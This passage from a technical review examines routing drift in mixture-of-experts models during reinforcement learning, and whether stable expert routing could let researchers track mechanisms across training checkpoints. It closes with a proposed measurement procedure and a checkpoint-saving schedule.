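In *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried holding the router fixed, copying the old router's scores, and reusing the old expert choices. None of the three made training satisfactorily stable in their test model, which had 85 million active parameters and learned a number puzzle.

That test differs from the one by Ma and colleagues in two ways. The small model used one expert out of eight, so any swap replaced the whole output of a layer. The replay reused the old weights' routing choices, which does not correct differences between the generating and training programs. Since Zhang and colleagues do not describe unfreezing the router partway, their result is only weak evidence about freezing it for part of fine-tuning.

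### Penalizing large shifts

Zhang and colleagues instead let the router move and give less weight to tokens whose routing scores have changed a lot. For each token, they compute

$$\gamma = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S_l} \big|\ln r_{l,i}^{\text{new}} - \ln r_{l,i}^{\text{old}}\big|\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of mixture layers, $S_l$ the experts that the old model chose in layer $l$, and $r_{l,i}$ the routing score of expert $i$. A token whose scores have not moved gets $\gamma = 1$. If every score changed by 10%, $\gamma$ would be about 0.9. A floor stops the weight from falling close to zero.

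This penalty can miss the near-tie problem. In the toy layer, if $r$ is the softmax weight over all experts, $\gamma$ stays above 0.999 because no score changed by much, so the ratio of 0.70 would barely change. The penalty responds to broad movement in the scores, whether or not that movement changes which experts are selected.

On five maths benchmarks, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 74.2 on average before training, 71.5 after GRPO and 77.1 after the new method. But the existing methods GSPO and GMPO, which have no routing penalty, both reached 76.4. Like the new method, they combine a response's token ratios into a geometric mean. If 10 tokens in a response of 1,000 have a ratio of 0.70 and the rest have 1, the mean is 0.996. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore seems to come from averaging out jumps in the token ratios, and the routing penalty adds at most 0.7 points.

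### Predicting where the router will go

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PR²*, keep replay but try to record routes that the router will still choose a few updates later. They give each router a small matrix that computes a correction to the router's scores from the hidden state. The corrected scores determine the experts during generation, and training replays those choices. Meanwhile, they train the matrix to match the current router's softmax weights on the same batch, so that it can predict how the router will change on the next one.

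For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the stored expert sets were compared with those the current router would choose at the end of training. Each batch was used for two updates. The overlap column is an estimate that counts "two or more" as exactly two.

| Method | Identical set | One expert differs | Two or more differ | Average overlap | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.9% | 19.6% | 3.5% | about 97% | 34.7 |
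| GRPO with replay of old routes | 88.8% | 11.0% | 0.2% | about 99% | 37.6 |
| GRPO with predicted routes | 91.5% | 8.4% | 0.1% | about 99% | 46.8 |

Better prediction of routes can't easily explain the last column. Going from GRPO to ordinary replay raised the share of identical sets by 12 points and the score by 3, while going from replay to prediction raised that share by less than 3 points and the score by 9. The correction also changes the expert weights during generation, so the responses come from a slightly different model, which may matter more than the stored routes. A run that predicted routes but generated text with the ordinary router would separate the two effects.

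The gains were smaller on other models. On Moonlight-16B-A3B, another open mixture model, prediction beat replay by 1.2 to 3.4 points. On OLMoE, prediction beat plain GRPO by 0.1 points with two updates per batch and by 1.9 points with eight. Replay with two updates did slightly worse than GRPO. Router drift therefore did little harm during reinforcement learning on OLMoE, the model with the best-documented pretraining. The training problems were simple, so harder tasks might give a different result.

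### Leaving out responses with high drift

Jin and colleagues remove the responses with the most drift and leave routing unconstrained for the rest. They measure a response's drift as the total variation distance between its expert loads during generation and during training, averaged over layers. Among responses of similar length, they remove the 8% with the most drift.

They tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, always with TIS. The table gives the average of the best AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 scores. The first three rows use each batch of 2,048 responses for 1, 4 or 16 successive updates. In the last row, generation and training run independently, so training can use responses from earlier versions of the model.

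| Updates per batch | GRPO | With replay | With TIS | With TIS and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| 4 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 65.5 | 67.0 |
| 16 | 46.7 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Independent | 57.1 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 65.4 |

Filtering made no difference when the responses were fresh and helped more as they became staler, which fits the idea that the filter removes harmful responses. But the experiment has no control that drops 8% of responses at random, or those with the largest mismatch in token probabilities, so it doesn't show that the routing signal itself matters. Like any comparison of loads, the drift score misses cases where tokens switch experts but each expert's load stays the same.

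Replay did worse than TIS in three of the four rows, while Ma and colleagues found the opposite. One difference between the studies is that Jin and colleagues generated text in 8-bit precision and trained in 16-bit, which can make the two programs' probabilities differ even when the experts match. TIS responds to any such difference, but replay corrects only the choice of experts. The replay runs also lacked TIS, so the table does not compare replay and filtering on equal terms.

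### Small differences in almost every token

The evidence from fine-tuning suggests stable routing, and the evidence from reinforcement learning suggests unstable routing. Much of the contrast comes from the measures.

| Models compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instella, base model and SFT | Rank correlation of expert loads | 0.788 |
| OLMoE, DPO model and final release | Rank correlation of neuron importance | 0.999 |
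| Qwen3, same weights in two programs | Tokens with identical experts in every layer | 6% |
| Qwen3, same weights in two programs | Identical experts in a given layer | about 90% |
| Qwen3, same weights in two programs | Average overlap, if one of eight experts differs each time | about 99% |
| Qwen3, old and current weights under GRPO | Identical experts in a given layer | 76.9% |
| Qwen3, old and current weights under GRPO | Average overlap | about 97% |

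Measured by overlap in the selected experts, routing that reinforcement-learning researchers find worryingly unstable is still more stable than OLMoE's was at 40% of pretraining. In fine-tuning, a few expert swaps at the selection cutoff change the output slightly, and the next update can correct for them. In reinforcement learning, the same swaps can distort or remove a token's gradient, because the loss uses the ratio of the token's probabilities under two sets of weights and clips that ratio at 0.8.

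The measures also cover different lengths of training. The GRPO drift figures compare weights a few updates apart, and the two-program figures involve no training. Small changes could still add up over a whole run, but Zhang and colleagues found that the share of tokens with unchanged routing rose as training went on, so the rate of change at least slows.

One figure in the table, for OLMoE's step from the DPO model to the final release, may cover a whole stage of reinforcement learning. The step probably used reinforcement learning, since Dong and colleagues say they followed OLMoE's original implementation when they trained the model on a reinforcement-learning set of maths problems. The importance ranking barely changed over that step. No one seems to have published the per-token overlap between any two of OLMoE's post-training releases. The releases are public, so anyone could measure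 it by running each one on the same text with the same program and listing the experts each token used.

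## Can settled routing be used to track mechanisms across training?

Most interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their answers, look only at finished models. Developmental interpretability explains a network by studying how its internal structure forms during training. This requires recognizing the same mechanism, a set of components that together do some job, across checkpoints. Experts might make this easier, because each keeps the same index number throughout training and the router sends many tokens to the same experts from early on.

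### An attention head that changed its job

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) followed the attention heads of a small dense model with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. Attention heads are parallel units in a layer that move information between tokens.

They measured how much of a head's weights the loss constrains. Let $\text{vol}(t)$ be the volume of weight settings around the trained ones that change the loss by less than $t$. The local learning coefficient is

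$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0}\, \log_2 \frac{\text{vol}(t/2)}{\text{vol}(t)}$$

For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, the loss stays below $t$ while $|w| < \sqrt{t}$. Halving $t$ divides the volume of this region by $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. A loss of $w^4$ is flatter near its minimum and gives $1/4$, and a weight with no effect on the loss gives 0. To get a value for one head, they varied only that head's weights. They could also compute the loss on one kind of text, such as code. The method assumes the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, so they trust the order of the heads' values more than the values themselves.

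The heads' curves were similar at first and then separated. Clustering the curves by shape reproduced a classification of the heads by function. Two heads that continue sequences from earlier in the text ended with nearly the same coefficient, but one of them had a clearly higher value on code. The text on which removing that head did the most harm was also more syntactic.

Head 7 in layer 0 changed function during training. At step 8,500, removing it harmed the prediction of one set of common token sequences. At the end of training, removing it mainly harmed the prediction of closing brackets, which a head in layer 1 also handles. Wang and colleagues suspected that head 7 and its neighbours had switched to supplying information to layer 1. When they disrupted only that connection, the loss on nested brackets began to rise at the point in training where they expected the switch.

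### Matching a component with its later self

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in Pythia, a family of dense language models with 154 public checkpoints each. One task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 began copying the right name after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The model still did the task using the same algorithm. At each checkpoint, the heads that were then doing the final copying and suppressing of names accounted for more than 70% of the measured effect. Someone tracking only head 6 would have wrongly concluded that the mechanism had disappeared.

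The components of a mechanism can also become harder to identify as training continues. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how consistently OLMo-2-1B, a dense model, used the same components across examples of a task. Consistency was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. It then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. Accuracy on several tasks was near chance for most of that period, so the early consistency may reflect components that do something general.

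Many researchers therefore track features instead of heads. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction is a feature, and many correspond to something people can name. But an autoencoder trained on a second checkpoint learns a new list, so feature 12 in one list has no connection with feature 12 in the other. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trained an autoencoder for each layer and checkpoint it studied in two Pythia models, then matched features across seven checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) calls such matching error-prone because autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights learn partly different features.

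A crosscoder avoids having to match features between checkpoints by learning one list of features for several checkpoints at once. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints. Putting their reconstructions back into the model usually raised its loss by less than 0.2, and the features developed from detectors of particular tokens into detectors of grammatical groups. In *Learning to Read Out*, each feature has one direction per checkpoint, so its direction, its strength and the tokens that activate it can all change while its index stays fixed. The crosscoder's design fixes the index, so a constant index does not show that the model still uses the feature in the same way.

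### The argument from expert numbers

An expert's number belongs to the model itself, which suggests the following argument:

1. Expert 5 of a given layer is the same set of weights at every checkpoint.
2. Once routing has settled, that expert receives mostly the same tokens.
3. What an expert does depends on the tokens it receives.
4. Researchers can therefore follow a mechanism through training by the numbers of its experts.

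Training never reorders the experts in a layer, so expert 5 at the end of training developed from expert 5 at the start. Attention heads also keep their positions, yet a head can change function during training. Every head processes every token, so this change doesn't affect which tokens the head processes. An expert processes only the tokens routed to it, so when a function moves from one expert to another, the routing usually changes too.

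How far an expert keeps its tokens is only partly known. Write $A_i^{(t)}$ for the set of tokens that expert $i$ receives at checkpoint $t$. Its retention is

$$R_i = \frac{|A_i^{(t)} \cap A_i^{(T)}|}{|A_i^{(t)}|}$$

The average of $R_i$ over a layer's experts, weighted by their loads, equals the layer's top-k saturation. A layer with 80% saturation therefore has an average retention of 80%, but some experts could have kept nearly all their tokens and others half. An expert can also keep all its old tokens and receive as many new ones, so the share of its current tokens that it already had must be calculated too. None of the saturation studies reports figures for individual experts.

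Routing can also become less closely tied to linguistic categories late in training. In the small English–German model of Gopinath and colleagues, the link between a word's linguistic category and its experts formed within the first few epochs (passes through the data). After epoch 8 it weakened in every mixture layer before levelling off again, while tokens spread more evenly over the experts. The layer with the strongest link stayed the same throughout.

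### Do an expert's tokens determine its function?

The best support for this premise is the gradient derivation of Ahrac and colleagues, in which an expert's router row and input weights build up from the same tokens. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) found something similar in toy models that compress and reconstruct lists of artificial features. When they set the router so that each expert started with its own group of features, each expert represented only the most important features in its group in clean, separate directions. With ordinary random starting weights, the link was looser. Of 1,000 experts, 387 represented exactly one feature cleanly. Those experts handled about 10% of all inputs but 67% of the inputs in which their feature was the only active one.

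In language models, each expert handles many kinds of token and probably has many functions. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted when each expert was selected and grouped them by meaning. An expert with one coherent subject would have all 20 features in a single group. In the last layer of OLMoE, each expert's features fell into 10.8 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for random features. One expert responds both to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

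High retention can hide the loss of a particular mechanism. Suppose an expert handles 20 equally common kinds of token, one of which is closing brackets. If only the brackets move to another expert, the first expert retains 95% of its tokens but no longer processes closing brackets. For tracking a mechanism, the useful figure is retention on the tokens where that mechanism operates.

Labelling an expert's function at each checkpoint would be a more direct test, but researchers disagree about how good such labels are. Herbst and colleagues labelled the experts in eight OLMoE layers and a few layers of two other models. Most labels had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.8. Lasy and colleagues point out that half the examples in that test were positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. In their own test, only 15% of the examples were positive.

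| Way of describing an expert | OLMoE | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Method of Lasy and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Herbst and colleagues label an expert starting from the tokens for which it produces its largest outputs, so testing the labels on routing may underrate how well they describe the expert's function. But even the best labels miss much of an expert's routing, so an expert could get different labels at two checkpoints without having changed.

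In OLMoE and OpenMoE, neuron rankings kept changing even where expert loads barely moved, which is further evidence that steady routing doesn't guarantee a steady function. OLMoE also sends each token to eight experts. They all receive the same input for that token but cannot all have the same function if the layer is to use them well, so an expert's input doesn't determine its function by itself.

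Expert numbers also cover only part of the model. The name-copying mechanism in Pythia consists mostly of attention heads, and expert routing doesn't apply to those. Within the feed-forward layers, the eight experts active for a token in OLMoE contain as many neurons as the one network in a comparable dense layer, so knowing their numbers makes a mechanism easier to find only if it depends on one or two of the eight.

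### Paths through several layers

Most mechanisms span several layers. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) argues that the sequence of experts a token visits has a clearer meaning than any single expert. It traced 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording the top expert in each layer. Colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce something and colons in clock times took visibly different paths.

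However, longer paths are less likely to survive further training. If a token keeps a given expert in each layer with probability 0.8, independently of the other layers, a path through four layers survives with probability $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$.

| Retention in each layer | Path through 4 layers | Path through 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (chance for OLMoE) | 0.02% | practically 0 |
| 60% | 13% | 0.03% |
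| 80% | 41% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 81% | 44% |

Because 80% was the highest value for any OLMoE layer at 40% of pretraining, 41% is a high estimate for an average path. It is still about 1,700 times the chance level, so a surviving path is good evidence that the routing is related.

Routing changes are probably not independent across layers. A token that goes to a different expert in layer 3 leaves that layer with a different hidden state, which can change its experts in later layers. Some tokens also have one expert that scores well above the rest in every layer, while others have near-ties in many. Both effects concentrate the changes on the same tokens, so more paths survive than if the changes were independent. If half the tokens had a per-layer retention of 95% and the other half 65%, the average would still be 80%, but about 50% of four-layer paths would survive. If the same 20% of tokens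 changed in every layer, 80% of paths would survive, and if no token changed in more than one layer, only 20% would. Counting the tokens that keep all four experts between two checkpoints measures path survival directly.

A path through high-scoring experts should have a retention above the layer's average, because an expert that ranks first for a token has further to fall before it leaves the top eight than one that ranks eighth. A path that must keep the same top expert in every layer, like the colon paths, is much more fragile. Over 48 layers, even 95% agreement in each layer would leave only about 9% of paths intact. It would be better to test at each checkpoint whether the paths still separate the three uses of the colon, which they might do perfectly even if every path had changed.

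### A procedure for following one mechanism

A tracking study needs a task whose mechanism lies largely in the feed-forward networks. In Pythia, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing a pronoun of the right gender depend little on attention heads, so both are reasonable candidates. The study could then proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the text.** Run the same prompts through every checkpoint, along with general text for comparison, in the same software and with dropout and other training noise switched off. If two programs are unavoidable, run one checkpoint through both as a control.
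2. **Measure overlap in each layer, corrected for chance.** Then do the same for each expert, on the tokens where the mechanism operates. The chance level for an expert is the share of these tokens that it receives at the later checkpoint, so a retention of 80% becomes 77% for an expert with an eighth of the tokens, but 67% for one with 40%.
3. **Force one checkpoint to use another's routes.** Record which experts each token uses at the earlier checkpoint, make the later one use the same experts for that text, and measure how much the loss on the task rises.
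4. **Check the neurons inside the matched expert.** Compare their importance at both checkpoints, using only tokens that the expert received both times, and then remove the top neurons to see whether the model needs them.

The third step tests whether the later experts can still perform the task when tokens follow the earlier checkpoint's routes. Suppose the task loss is 2.00 with the later checkpoint's own routes, 2.05 with the earlier ones, and 2.25 when random experts replace the same number of selections. The earlier routes then raise the loss a fifth as much as the random changes do, so the earlier division of tokens still suits the later weights. Without the random comparison, the 0.05 rise could also mean that the experts are interchangeable, as they nearly are for many easy tokens.

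A list of expert numbers can be transferred between checkpoints even if the model has changed how it encodes information in the hidden states, whereas copying the router's parameters would fail in that case. The weights that scale the forced experts' outputs always sum to 1 in the replay that Jin and colleagues analyse, but not in OLMoE. In OLMoE, forced experts that the later router ranks low would get tiny weights, and the layer's output would shrink. Rescaling the weights to their usual total would prevent this.

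The neuron check also needs a control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* removed the components of OLMo-2-1B that mattered most for a multiple-choice task about colours. With a limit of 10% of the components, removing random ones did as much damage. With a limit of 30%, accuracy fell from 93–98% to 28–30%, while random removal left it at 38–63%. Removal tests are uninformative at early checkpoints, where the model can't yet do the task. Expert choices can be largely in place by then, so a path may exist long before the mechanism that later uses it.

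A neuron's importance score must account for how often its expert runs. In six finished models, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* divided each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert received. After this adjustment, important neurons still overlapped more between texts from the same domain than between texts from different domains, but the link between those neurons and the routing weakened.

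Researchers have used parts of this procedure for other purposes. The closest method to forced routes is the routing replay in the reinforcement-learning paper *PR2* (Dong et al., 2026), but its two sets of weights are only a few updates apart.

| Step | Closest published work | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same text at every checkpoint | Muennighoff and colleagues, Jha and colleagues, Ahrac and colleagues | Prompts for one mechanism |
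| Overlap in each layer | Muennighoff and colleagues, Kang and colleagues | Correction for chance, figures for single experts |
| Forced routes | *PR2* | Distant checkpoints from pretraining |
| Neurons inside experts | *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* | One expert and one mechanism instead of whole layers and domains |

None of these studies combines all four steps. OLMoE's checkpoints and training data are public, so all four could be done without a new training run. The procedure could also extend to the tuned releases, since the importance rankings changed little after supervised fine-tuning.

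### A task that researchers still call open

In October 2025, Chaudhari and colleagues left for future work the questions of how training differs between mixture-of-experts and dense models and when specialization emerges. A year later, Lasy and colleagues listed tracking routing across checkpoints as one of their open directions. They think it could show when and how experts specialize and how early training shapes routing, and they suggest following the approach of developmental interpretability, citing the work on attention heads.

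Several groups have already measured which experts tokens go to at successive checkpoints, and Ahrac and colleagues followed the link between router scores and expert responses from random initialization onwards. But nobody has connected those measurements to what particular experts compute.

Running the method of Lasy and colleagues at every checkpoint would bring back the matching problem. The method describes experts through autoencoder features, and for OLMoE they trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on 100 million tokens. Autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint would number their features differently. The descriptions were also worse where the autoencoder reconstructed the hidden states poorly, so an expert could seem to lose its specialization because one checkpoint had a worse autoencoder. Training one crosscoder on all the checkpoints would fix the numbering, and the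 expert numbers would link the two analyses. One could then ask which features predict the selection of expert 5 at step 5,000 and which of them still do at the end of training.

### Which checkpoints to save

Routing changes fastest at the start of training, so evenly spaced checkpoints miss most of its formation. Other structures also form early. In Pythia models of different sizes, heads that continue repeated sequences appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-copying heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion. At OLMoE's batch size, 2 to 8 billion tokens corresponds to roughly steps 500 to 1,900, well before its first public checkpoint at step 5,000. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, most feature events, such as appearance and disappearance, fell in the first 7% of training.

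Pythia's developers saved checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, which leaves a gap between steps 512 and 1,000. In the small models of Jha and colleagues, much of the routing formed within a few hundred steps. A schedule for a run like OLMoE's could include step 0, the powers of two up to 64, every 100th step up to 5,000, and then checkpoints whose step numbers are each 25% higher than the previous one. For 1.22 million steps, this would produce about 83 checkpoints, a third of the number OLMoE's developers saved. About seven of them would fall between 76 and 399 billion tokens, the range in which OLMo-2-1B's use of its components changed most.

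Routing records take far less space than weights. An expert's number, from 0 to 63, fits in one byte, so recording the eight experts chosen for each of 100,000 tokens in each of 16 layers takes 12.8 megabytes. OLMoE's weights take about 28 gigabytes at four bytes each. Recording the choices every 50 steps for the whole run would produce about 310 gigabytes, the size of 11 full checkpoints, and would add negligible computation. Dai and colleagues kept such a record every 500 steps.

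Routing records cover only text chosen in advance and don't show what the experts compute, so a run also needs full checkpoints. The most useful extra checkpoints are those saved just before and just after a planned change, such as a new data mix or the final drop in the learning rate. The last public OpenMoE checkpoint before its switch of data and objective came 180 billion tokens earlier, so comparing it with a later checkpoint mixes the effect of the switch with any routing changes that happened before it.
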